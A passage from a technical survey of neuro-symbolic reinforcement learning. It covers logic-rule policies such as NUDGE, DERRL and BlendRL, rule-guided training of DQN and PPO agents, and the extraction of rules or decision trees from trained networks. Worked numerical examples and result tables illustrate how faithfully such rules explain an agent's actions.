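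Unlike the logical "and", the soft versions can make a long rule look weak even when each of its conditions probably holds. Multiplying the values of ten conditions that are each 0.9 true, for example, gives only 0.35. Hazra and De Raedt instead use the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which adds the values of two conditions and subtracts 1, with a floor at 0. Its general form gives exactly 0 for ten conditions at 0.9.

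The softmax also makes the choice of action less certain. If one action has a value of 1 and the only other action has a value of 0, a plain softmax gives the first a probability of just 0.73. With four actions, that probability is at most 0.48, so an agent that samples from the softmax would act against a perfectly satisfied rule more than half the time, unless its designers scale the values up or have it always take the top action. Someone reading the rules also needs to know which of these changes, if either, the designers made.

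### Where the candidate rules come from

Jiang and Luo's 2019 system, neural logic reinforcement learning (NLRL), generates its candidate rules from templates, which fix features such as the number of conditions. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an encoder that maps a state to a set of atoms before the reasoning, and a decoder that maps the values of action atoms to probabilities after it. In NLRL, the encoder marks each atom as either present or absent. Jiang and Luo left a neural encoder for raw images to future work.

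NLRL learned near-optimal policies on its small training tasks, but the number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of possible conditions. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The templates also allow many rules that a person would have no reason to write.

NUDGE, the 2023 system of Delfosse and colleagues, uses a trained neural network to narrow the search. It starts from a very general rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and makes variants by adding one condition at a time, such as "and the enemy is close by". It scores each variant $R$ on a set of recorded states $\mathcal{X}$:

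$$\mathrm{score}(R)=\frac{1}{N(R)}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{X}}\pi_{\text{net}}(s)\cdot\pi_R(s).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{net}}(s)$ is the vector of the network's action probabilities, $\pi_R(s)$ is the vector of probabilities from a policy that contains only rule $R$, and their dot product is large when the two agree. $N(R)$ measures how often the rule's conditions hold. Without it, very general rules would score well just because they apply everywhere. NUDGE keeps the best $k$ variants, refines them again, and then uses reward to train weights for all the rules it kept.

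The network helps choose the rules but is not part of the finished policy. NUDGE's rules accurately describe how the NUDGE agent acts. They don't necessarily describe how the network behaves, because the last stage of training rewards a high return rather than agreement with the network's behavior.

The weights are an essential part of that account. Delfosse and colleagues set all the rule weights in trained NUDGE agents to 1 and left the rules and soft facts unchanged. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, the average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as the 0.57 from random play.

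A rule's name can also imply more than its mechanism supports. NUDGE allows several rules for one game action, and Delfosse and colleagues label them for readability, writing `right_to_key` where the program has only a numbered version of `right`. "To the key" is their interpretation. It is reasonable because the rule's conditions mention the key, but the agent does not represent a purpose and would behave identically under any other label.

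An advantage of running the rules directly is that editing a rule changes the agent's behaviour. In one game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. In a variant, colour determines which fish are safe. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the size condition with a colour condition, and their agent, NUDGE, scored 3.26 without retraining. A neural agent trained on the original game by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, scored −0.37. The comparison favours NUDGE, because a person edited its rules to fit the variant and could not edit the network in the same way. But NUDGE also did far better in a variant that needed no edit, a larger level with five enemies instead of one. It scored 3.60 there, and the network scored −20.88.

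### Weights on conditions

Hazra and De Raedt's system, DERRL, avoids enumerating rules by using a small network to give each possible condition a probability of belonging to the rule for a given action. With $m$ possible conditions, DERRL has $2m$ trainable numbers, compared with $m(m-1)/2$ for NLRL's two-condition rules, and an episode runs about ten times faster than in NLRL. In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) also put weights on predicates instead of whole rules, and they report much better scaling.

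In DERRL, the probabilities also affect the value of a satisfied rule. If a rule has two conditions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7 and both hold, its value is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. If the one competing rule has a value of 0, the softmax gives the first rule's action a probability of 0.62.

The average returns show what a policy in terms of objects and relations gains over a plain neural network when the task changes:

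| Agent | DoorKey, as trained | DoorKey, more keys and doors | Blocks, as trained | Blocks, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERRL | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| NLRL | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The network still did best on the original DoorKey task. In the blocks task, the two logical systems, NLRL and DERRL, have the same training scores but different rules. One of NLRL's rules moves block X onto block Y if X is on top of its stack and the goal is to have X on Y. The rule doesn't check that Y is clear, so it fails when Y is underneath X. This fault didn't show in the training scores, but a person could find it by reading the rule. DERRL's version includes the missing check.

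### Turning a trained network into a logic program

Most of these systems need people to limit the possible rules in advance, for example with templates. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) instead trains a network whose structure allows it to be converted to logic afterwards. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands". The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, with one "or" node per action.

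Each input $x_i$ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and each node computes

$$y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+b\Big),\qquad b=d\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big),$$

with $d=1$ for "and" and $d=-1$ for "or". Take two inputs with weights of 6. For an "and" node, $b$ is −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1. For an "or" node, $b$ is +6, so one true input is enough. A weight of −6 means "not", and a weight of 0 drops the input. At the start of training, $d$ has a size of only 0.1, because the network may fail to learn any rules under the full logical bias. It grows to 1 over time.

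A softmax over the raw outputs of the "or" nodes gives the action probabilities, and PPO trains the network on reward. Extra loss terms push the weights of the "or" layer towards ±6 and the outputs of the "and" nodes towards ±1. Another term makes each "or" node's own output agree with the probability of its action, so that when the policy is almost certain of one action, only that action's node is true.

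The conversion first deletes every connection that can be removed without changing the agent's path or, in random tasks, without changing any action probability by more than a set tolerance. It then rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, deletes connections again, and writes each node as a rule.

When a policy needs action probabilities, Baugh and colleagues round only the "and" layer, because rounding both layers would lose them. For each combination of true and false values that layer's nodes can produce, they record the action probabilities that the unrounded "or" layer assigns. The result is a program in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities. For a deterministic policy, they round both layers and write the program in answer set programming, a logic language without probabilities.

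A short corridor shows why this matters. The agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right end, but in the second square the controls are reversed, so "left" moves it right. If the agent knows which square it is in, two rules are enough:

```
action(left)  :- in_s_1
action(right) :- not in_s_1
```

If it sees only the walls beside it, the second and third squares look the same. An agent that always goes left there, or always goes right, never arrives. One trained agent learned this rule for squares without walls (`\+` means "not"):

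```
0.581::action(left); 0.419::action(right) :-
    \+ left_wall_present, \+ right_wall_present
```

The ideal split is half and half, which takes nine steps on average. This agent's probabilities give about 9.3. Rounding them to "go left" would simplify the rule, but the agent would never finish. The probabilities are therefore part of the explanation, but the program doesn't include the reason for them, which is that the agent can't tell two squares apart.

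These programs can be long, because ten remaining "and" nodes can produce up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own line of probabilities. ProbLog is also slow, so Baugh and colleagues measured the programs' returns by running the rounded network, whose probabilities matched the programs' to three decimal places.

### What rounding changes

Rounding can change what the agent does. In Blackjack, the trained network won 42.2% of games when it sampled its actions, and its rounded version won 40.8%. The network's preferred action differed from that of a standard reference policy in 21% of states, and the rounded version's differed in 28%. Baugh and colleagues traced the change to the rounding step.

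In one failed run, rounding the weights led the program to recommend two actions at once. An "or" node combined three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In a certain state, only the condition with weight 0.76 held, and the node's output was −0.86, which counts as false. After rounding, all three weights were 6, so this condition alone was enough to make the node true. The original network gave the conditions different weights, which an "or" of equal conditions can't express.

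This run came from a grid corridor with three doors, where the agent sees a 3-by-3 patch in front of it and an extra layer invents predicates from that view. Of 32 runs, 26 learned to finish the corridor within the step limit, and 25 of those produced a working logic program. Taxi, a game of fetching and delivering a passenger, was harder. Baugh and colleagues couldn't train their network on it directly, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. Even when the rounded versions always took their top action, they failed to finish from about 3 of the 300 starting positions.

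The program for the three doors includes the rules `action(forward) :- a_2` and `action(toggle) :- a_3`, where "toggle" opens or closes a door. `a_2` and `a_3` are invented predicates whose names carry no meaning, so Baugh and colleagues search for the smallest set of observations that defines each one. They find that `a_3` means "there is a closed door one step ahead", which is a sensible reason to toggle. But `a_2` means "there is a wall in the top right corner of the view". The agent goes forward because of that wall, and this works because the corridor never changes. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't give a general reason for going forward. Baugh and colleagues also say these definitions are only one possible set, so other observations may fit the same predicates equally well.

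A person can edit a deterministic program and convert it back into a network, because each rule corresponds to a definite pattern of weights at 6, 0 and −6. Baugh and colleagues tried this on two new versions of the corridor. In one, the agent has to use "toggle" in front of the goal instead of stepping onto it. They changed the rule for going forward and added one for toggling at the goal:

```
action(forward) :- not a_1, a_2
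action(toggle)  :- a_1, not a_3, a_12
```

The edited agent finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the old corridor failed. The edited policy also runs much faster as a network than as a logic program. However, the conversion leaves the layer that invents the predicates neural, and an editor has to understand `a_1` and `a_12` well enough to use them correctly.

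### When a network shares control

Some behaviour is hard to write as rules. A rule can tell a player to climb a ladder, but timing a punch depends on small differences in position and speed. BlendRL therefore runs a neural policy on the pixels alongside a logic policy on the objects, and mixes their action probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a\mid s)+(1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a\mid s).$$

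The blending weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes from state to state. Either a neural network or a separate set of weighted rules can compute it. In Kangaroo, the blending rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is around. Training adjusts both policies and the blending weights together. A language model wrote the rules from short descriptions of the game.

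Suppose that only "jump" and "right" are available and $\beta$ is 0.7. The network gives "jump" a probability of 0.8, and the rules give "right" a probability of 0.9.

| | Network, × 0.7 | Rules, × 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.41 |

The most likely action is "jump", but the strongest rule supports going right. If an interface prints that rule beside the agent's jump, it gives a reason for an action the agent didn't take. The network contributed 0.56 of the 0.59 probability of jumping, or 95%. Even if the agent goes right, a third of that action's probability comes from the network, so the rule is only part of the reason.

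With these numbers, the rules' preferred action, "right", becomes the likelier one once $\beta$ drops below 0.57, rather than 0.5. BlendRL can also use $\beta$ as a switch that gives the network full control whenever $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. At a $\beta$ of 0.55, the mixture would favour going right, but the switch would favour jumping. A correct explanation therefore has to include both policies, the value of $\beta$ and how the system uses it. Shindo and colleagues' displays show the important pixels and the important facts together, weighted by $\beta$.

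Their training method makes mixed decisions more common by adding a bonus of $-\beta\log\beta-(1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$, which is meant to keep the agent from relying on only one of its two parts. The bonus is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and only 0.06 when $\beta$ is 0.99. Its coefficient is small, 0.01, but it still encourages evenly shared control, where attributing an action to either part is hardest.

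The scores show how much the network adds. The NUDGE agents in this comparison used the same rules as BlendRL, without the neural part.

| Game | Rules only (NUDGE) | Network only (PPO) | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 3,058 | 790 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 64 | 837 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 122 | 2,080 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

Neither part of BlendRL comes close to the mixture on its own. PPO is a weak neural baseline in two of these games, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where a deep Q-network, which learns action values, scored higher (2,696 and 2,794). BlendRL also outscored the deep Q-network in both games.

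The scores are less encouraging for explanation. Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell the language model that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. The agents learned these skills through the network, so no rule in the printed policy describes them. In Seaquest, the rules cover collecting divers and surfacing for air, and an agent that follows them alone scores 64, so most of what the full agent does well has no logical explanation.

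The blending rules explain some of this, because they show when the network has control. In Seaquest, the rule that gives control to the network near an enemy has a weight of 0.98, while the rule that gives control to logic when oxygen is low has a weight of 0.02. The logic policy still includes the action rule "go up for air if oxygen is low", but with an enemy nearby, low oxygen barely shifts control towards that policy. A person who read only the action rules would expect the submarine to surface far more reliably than these weights suggest.

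### Rules that guide a network while it learns

BlendRL keeps its rules in the finished policy. Rules can also serve as advice during training, which helps when rewards are so rare that a network seldom finds one by chance. In *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli take rules that other researchers' systems learned on small tasks and use them to train a deep Q-network on larger ones.

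An agent with such a network usually takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Training starts with a large $\varepsilon$ and lowers it. Veronese and colleagues use the rules to change both kinds of choice, with a confidence level $\rho$ for the rules. When the agent explores, actions that the rules suggest get weight $\rho$, the others get $1-\rho$, and the system scales the weights to add up to 1. DoorKey has five actions. If the rules suggest one of them and $\rho$ is 0.8, an exploring agent takes it with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5 instead of 0.2.

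When the agent doesn't explore, the method multiplies each estimated value $Q(s,a)$ by $1+\varepsilon w_a$, where $w_a$ is the scaled weight. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the agent takes the suggested action unless another action's estimate is more than a third higher. At 0.3, the margin shrinks to 11%. This works only for positive estimates, because multiplying a negative value by a larger factor lowers it further. A network's early estimates can be negative even though rewards in these tasks never are.

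The DoorKey rules came from Hazra and De Raedt's 5-by-5 grid with one key and one door. Veronese and colleagues tuned the deep Q-network on an 8-by-8 grid with one key, where all the methods they compared did well. They kept the same settings for grids with two or four keys and for 16-by-16 grids. The rule-guided agents beat both a plain deep Q-network and one that received extra rewards from a reward machine. In an earlier version of the paper, Veronese and colleagues reported that the rule-guided agents' average return on the harder 8-by-8 maps was more than twice the plain network's. On a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, every method did badly. Checking the rules added at most about 5% to the training time.

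Most of the benefit came from adjusting the value estimates. On the 8-by-8 grid with four keys, that change alone did almost as well as the full method, while guided exploration alone helped less but sped up the very beginning of training.

### Two ways to guide policy optimization

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* applies the same idea to PPO, where the network outputs action probabilities. One version multiplies the probability of each suggested action by $1+\lambda\varepsilon_t$, where $\lambda$ is the trust in the rules and $\varepsilon_t$ falls during training, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At full strength, this doubles a suggested action's probability before rescaling, so 0.2 becomes 0.33, but 0.01 becomes only 0.02. The rules therefore have little effect on an action to which the network already gives a very low probability. In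 the deep Q-network, guided exploration would still try that action half the time.

The other version leaves the agent's choices alone and adds a term to the training loss. It builds a reference policy that gives suggested actions more probability, and compares the network with it:

$$L^{\text{sym}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(q\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(q,0.8,1.2)\,\hat{A}\right)\right],\qquad q=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

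$\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage of the action, and "clip" keeps $q$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Training adjusts the policy to increase $L^{\text{sym}}$. Suppose the reference policy gives the suggested action a probability of 0.5 and each of the other four 0.125. If an action turns out well, this term pushes its probability up to 0.6 if it is the suggested action, but only to 0.15 otherwise. If an action turns out badly, the term pushes its probability down, even if it is the suggested action. The term therefore never rewards an action just for following the rules, but it gives good actions more support if they do.

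The two versions did well on different tasks. The product did best on the large DoorKey grids and was the only method to come close to the optimum on a 16-by-16 grid with four keys. In OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches coffee and mail or visits rooms in order, the product learned fastest but levelled off on the harder tasks, and the loss term reached the highest final returns. In WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a set order of colours, the product did best when the task had two such sequences, and the loss term did worse than plain PPO. The paper suggests that changing the loss early in training restricts exploration too much. The loss term can only strengthen good actions that the agent has already tried, so it helps little when successes are very rare.

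### What happens when the advice is wrong

Neither line of work tests deliberately false rules, such as "pick up the key that doesn't match the door". The evidence covers rules that are incomplete or don't quite fit the new task, some of which are bad advice.

In one OfficeWorld task, the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. The rules come from a task with only coffee, so they direct the agent to the office once it has the coffee, even without the mail. In the deep Q-network's room-visiting task, the agent has to visit rooms A, B and C, but the rules cover only A and B. The rule for B depends only on whether the agent has visited A, so it keeps directing the agent back to B after it has been there. The guided agents still did better on average than the plain network in both tasks.

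Relying too heavily on such rules hurts performance. On the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the deep Q-network's returns dropped when $\rho$ was close to 1, and also when it was 0.5 or lower. At 0.5 every action gets the same weight, so the rules have no effect. For the loss term in PPO, a high, constant strength often suppressed exploration, and a strength that faded to zero worked best.

For the product, giving the rules a permanent influence by keeping $\varepsilon_t$ at 0.2 or 0.4 instead of letting it reach zero tended to help on the largest DoorKey grids and the longest WaterWorld task, but slightly lowered the final return on the easiest OfficeWorld task. The deep Q-network in DoorKey also kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 until the end of training. "Guidance during training" therefore covers both agents whose finished policy is entirely neural and agents that were still getting help from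 the rules when training stopped.

### Does the trained agent still follow the rules?

A rule that helped an agent learn explains the finished agent's actions only if the agent still follows it. A higher return doesn't show that the agent does, because advice can help an agent reach its first reward and be useless after that.

One can measure how often the agent follows the rules. Let $D$ be a set of states that the finished agent visits, with the rules' influence switched off, and let $A_{\text{rule}}(s)$ be the set of actions that the rules suggest in state $s$. The rate of agreement is

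$$\frac{\left|\{s\in D:\pi(s)\in A_{\text{rule}}(s)\}\right|}{\left|\{s\in D:A_{\text{rule}}(s)\neq\emptyset\}\right|}.$$

This is fidelity measured only in states where the rules produce a suggestion. Neither the deep Q-network papers nor the PPO paper reports it.

A good agent's rate of agreement with a supplied rule could be surprisingly low. DoorKey's pickup rule applies as soon as a matching key is in view and the agent's hands are empty. If the key is four squares straight ahead, a competent agent steps forward three times and then picks it up. The rule suggests "pick up" at all four steps, so the agent agrees with it only once in four decisions, even though it has learned the behavior the rule was meant to teach.

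High agreement would also need a comparison with an equally skilled agent that never received any rules, because any agent that solves DoorKey picks up the right key at some point. If that agent agrees with the rules just as often, the agreement reflects the task and is little evidence that the advice had an influence. A stronger test would be to change a fact that the rule depends on, such as the colour of the door, and check whether the agent changes its action as the rule predicts.

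### Soft advice and hard limits

These forms of guidance are all soft, because the agent can still take an action that the rules discourage. A hard constraint removes the action altogether. This is called shielding when a separate check blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them. The PPO paper notes that full confidence in the rules would amount to shielding and make the search over actions incomplete. For example, an agent allowed to do only what DoorKey's pickup rule suggests would never walk up to the key.

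Hard limits therefore work better for prohibitions than for incomplete advice. If a shield blocks "step forward" whenever there is lava ahead, and it stays in place after training, then "the agent didn't step forward because there was lava ahead" is a reliable explanation as long as the grounding detects lava correctly. But the shield leaves several actions open, so it doesn't explain why the agent turned left instead of right. If the shield is used only during training, the finished agent has to be tested to see how well it follows even the prohibition.

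DERRL has what Hazra and De Raedt call semantic constraints, which are penalties that discourage certain conditions from appearing together in a rule. For example, `equal(X,Y)` and `equal(Y,X)` mean the same thing, so a rule doesn't need both. DERRL multiplies the probabilities of the two conditions, scales the product by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the loss. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.56 times that strength. Training can still produce a rule with both conditions if the gain in return outweighs the penalty, but anyone can spot this by reading the finished rules.

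These constraints make DERRL's rules shorter and speed up learning, but they do not forbid any action in any state. The rules explain the agent's actions because the agent computes its action probabilities from them, and it would do so even without the constraints.

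## Extracting rules from a trained network

Often a network already works well, and someone wants to know what it does without training a new agent. They can record the actions it chooses and fit rules to them. The network is the teacher, and the rule-based policy that imitates it is the student. Success is usually measured by fidelity, the share of states in a stated set where the two choose the same action. Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, notes that people tend to assume symbolic rules make a policy easier to interpret, but lack principled ways to measure how faithfully the rules describe a network.

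### From driving records to logic examples

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from a deep Q-network that drives a car through an intersection. The network receives the position, velocity and heading of up to fifteen vehicles and chooses between `slower`, `faster` and `idle`, which keeps the current speed. The agent receives a penalty of 5 for a collision and rewards for driving fast and for arriving.

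A hand-written feature map first turns each state into a list of facts:

- `obs_is_close(V, D)` and `obs_is_far(V, D)` compare the distance to vehicle V with a number D between 0 and 100.
- `obs_is_crossing(V)` and `ego_is_crossing` mean that vehicle V, or the agent's own car, is crossing the intersection.
- `same_lane(V)` and `obs_front(V)` mean that vehicle V is in the agent's lane, or directly in front of it.

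Each recorded decision then becomes an example with three parts. If the agent brakes while vehicle 3 crosses nearby, the context is the list of facts in that state, the included action is `slower`, and the excluded actions are `idle` and `faster`. A set of rules reproduces the example if, given the context, it implies `slower` but not `idle` or `faster`.

The examples go to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which means that it searches for logical rules that account for examples. Its search space contains every rule with an action as the head and a body made of the facts above and numerical comparisons. A rule in this language could look like this:

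```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, D), D <= 20
```

ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules, counted in atoms, that reproduces the examples. For the fully trained driver, it found rules that set the speed mainly by the distance to crossing vehicles and suggest `faster` only if no other vehicle is in the way. The rules have no order, so a state can trigger several actions at once, or none.

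The rules often cannot reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. If the feature map gives two states the same facts, but the network brakes in one and keeps its speed in the other, no set of these rules can get both right. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) describes how ILASP can tolerate such cases. Each example carries a penalty, and ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they fail to reproduce. If every penalty is 1, a rule with four atoms is worth adding only if it accounts for more than four further examples. ILASP would therefore leave out a four-atom rule for an emergency stop that appears three times in the records, however reliably the network performs the stop.

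### Four measures for a set of rules

Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the agent took in a recorded state $s$, and $H(s)$ the set of actions that the rules $H$ suggest there. The activation rate of an action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\left|\{s:\pi(s)=a\ \text{and}\ a\in H(s)\}\right|}{\left|\{s:\pi(s)=a\}\right|}.$$

Feature coverage is the share of the rules' conditions that use a given predicate. It measures how prominent the predicate is in the text of the rules, so a rule that fires once counts as much as one that fires constantly.

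The other two measures compare two sets of rules, which may come from different agents or from different stages of one agent's training. Syntactic distance compares their wording. If $\mathcal{B}_1$ and $\mathcal{B}_2$ are the sets of rule bodies that each has for an action, the distance is

$$1-\frac{|\mathcal{B}_1\cap\mathcal{B}_2|}{|\mathcal{B}_1\cup\mathcal{B}_2|}.$$

If each set has two rules for `slower` and the sets share one, there are three distinct bodies, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Bodies must match exactly, so `D <= 20` and `D <= 21` count as completely different.

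Semantic distance applies the same formula to the actions that the two rule sets suggest in a state, $H_1(s)$ and $H_2(s)$, and averages the result over many states. In a state where one set suggests only `slower` and the other suggests both `slower` and `idle`, the distance is 0.5. The change from 20 to 21 would barely affect the average.

### Why a high activation rate can mislead

Activation rate divides by the number of times the agent took the action. It therefore ignores states in which the rules call for the action and the agent does something else. Take 100 recorded states with these counts:

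| | Rules suggest `slower` | Rules don't suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent slows down | 18 | 2 |
| Agent does something else | 42 | 38 |

The activation rate is 18/20, or 90%. But the rules suggest braking in 60 states and the agent brakes in only 18 of them, so a prediction of braking based on the rules would be wrong 70% of the time. In the extreme case, three rules that suggest `slower`, `idle` and `faster` under all conditions would have an activation rate of 100% for every action without explaining any of the agent's choices.

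The excluded actions in the examples discourage such rules while ILASP is learning, but they don't help when someone applies finished rules to a new environment, as Veronese and colleagues also do. Reporting the 30% next to the 90% would solve the problem.

The rate for a whole set of rules is harder to interpret because the paper defines it as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, and that sum could exceed 100%.

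### What the measures showed

In the intersection, `slower` and `faster` had high activation rates and `idle` had a lower one. Veronese and colleagues point out that the agent keeps its speed in many different situations, and that holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one. The feature map probably contributes to the lower rate, because it uses only the vehicles' positions. The rules therefore can't distinguish these cases, although the network receives the velocities.

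Most conditions in the extracted rules used predicates about distance and crossing, while `same_lane` and `obs_front` were almost unnecessary. During training, the rules grew closer to the final set in both wording and suggestions, but the suggestions converged more steadily.

The second test was a simulated warehouse where two agents carry requested shelves to delivery points. Each agent sees a 7-by-7 area around itself. The overall activation rate rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training. If the final rate is an average, the final rules miss about 70% of what the agents do, and if it is a sum over four actions, they miss even more.

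The rate for `load`, which picks up or puts down a shelf, rose considerably, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that movements are interchangeable, since three left turns have the same effect as one right turn, but nothing can replace `load`. Two of one agent's movement rules suggest another reason:

```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north, D), D <= 1
right   :- ego(g), goal(east, D), D >= 1
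```

`ego(n)` means that the agent is carrying nothing, and `ego(g)` that it is carrying a requested shelf. The first rule selects `forward` when a shelf is just to the north. This action moves the agent in whatever direction it is facing, and none of the predicates records that direction. If "north" is a fixed direction on the map, the rule sends the agent towards the shelf only when it happens to face north. A missing heading would make turns and forward steps hard to describe, but would matter much less for `load`.

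This agent's ten rules contain 24 conditions, not counting numerical comparisons. Ten of these use `ego`, and three use `agent`, which gives the other agent's position. To check whether such counts reflect importance, Veronese and colleagues randomly changed the constants in one predicate at a time, for example from `ego(g)` to `ego(b)`, and recalculated the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed `ego` or `good_shelf` and least when they changed `agent`.

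They also applied the rules to warehouses with 80 shelves instead of 32. Most activation rates fell, but the rate for `load` stayed high, so they suggest the loading rules could be reused. However, a high rate means only that the rules usually agree with the agent when it loads a shelf. It doesn't measure how often they call for loading at the wrong time.

In the third test, two defenders try to stay near a target and keep an adversary away from it. The defenders have the same task, but their rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the defenders divide the work, with each covering a different landmark. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the extraction, because semantic distance compares the extracted rules rather than the networks. One could measure this effect by extracting rules twice from the same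 agent, using different recordings.

In both multi-agent tests, the distances kept changing after the returns levelled off. The return curve alone would have suggested that the agents had stopped learning.

### Decision trees and the states that matter

If a student trained only on the teacher's records makes a mistake, it may reach a state the teacher never visited, for which it has no examples. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation method from 2011, addresses this by collecting data while the student acts. It records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reached, adds these examples to the data and trains the student again.

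Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger to extract decision trees. Their method, VIPER, also takes into account how much a wrong action would cost. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the teacher's values. Suppose a pole is nearly upright, and pushing left is worth 100 while pushing right is worth 99. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the values are 100 and 5, the weight is 95. VIPER draws its training data in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 95 times as often as the first. It then fits a tree with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, and after many rounds keeps the best tree.

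The weights made the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, using positions and velocities instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER's trees still aren't the smallest possible.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them exhaustively. They extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver then found a starting position from which it could lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't fail in this case, so the fault was specific to the tree, though the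 network may fail in other cases that nobody has found. After they added one node to the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

A policy written as a decision tree can still be long. VIPER needed a tree of 3 nodes to balance a pole, but one of 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 50 inputs have about 1,800 leaves per agent at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, kept their tree to 100 leaves. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and one of the network's top three actions in 99.9%. The first figure is the relevant one for an operator who wants to know why the network chose a particular switch.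 In more than a fifth of test states, the tree chose a different action from the network.

### A network rewritten as a program

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extracts an ordered rule list from a teacher, a PPO network with fixed weights. The rules run in Prolog, a logic programming language. In a small environment, the method records the network's top-ranked action in every reachable state. In a larger one, it collects states with DAgger.

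It then builds the list one rule at a time. For each action it tries conditions from a fixed vocabulary, adds up to three of them, and scores the resulting rule by its coverage times its precision. Suppose the network picks up the key in 40 states, and coverage means the share of those states in which the rule holds. A rule that holds in all 40 and in 40 others scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If another condition narrows it to 36 states, 34 of them correct, it scores 0.85 × 0.94 = 0.80. The method adds the best rule to the list, sets aside the states it covers, and starts again with the rest. A default action completes the list. In Prolog, a "cut" at the end of each rule stops the program from trying later rules once one has fired. (A further stage edits the program to increase its return.)

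One of the lists for the DoorKey grid, in simplified notation, is:

```
1. go_towards(goal) :- path_to(goal)
2. pick_up          :- facing(key)
3. toggle           :- facing(door), holding(key)
4. toggle           :- facing(door)
5. go_towards(key)  :- path_to(key)
6. go_towards(door) :- path_to(door)
7. turn_right       :- not clear_ahead
8. otherwise toggle
```

Rule 1 can't fire until the door is open, because there is no path to the goal before then. Rule 3 is unnecessary, since rule 4 gives the same action in every state where rule 3 applies. Rule 4 has a fault. If the agent faces the locked door without the key, it will keep trying to open the door until time runs out. A reader can find this fault in the rules in a minute, but it would be hard to find in a network with 12,038 parameters. To learn whether the network has the same fault, one would have to put it in that state.

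Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks on 8-by-8 grids, extracted a list from each, and ran the lists unchanged on other sizes. The comparison includes decision trees built from the same relational features as the lists, and trees built from the row and column numbers of the agent and the objects. These are the average returns, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of the runs:

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
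|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog list | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
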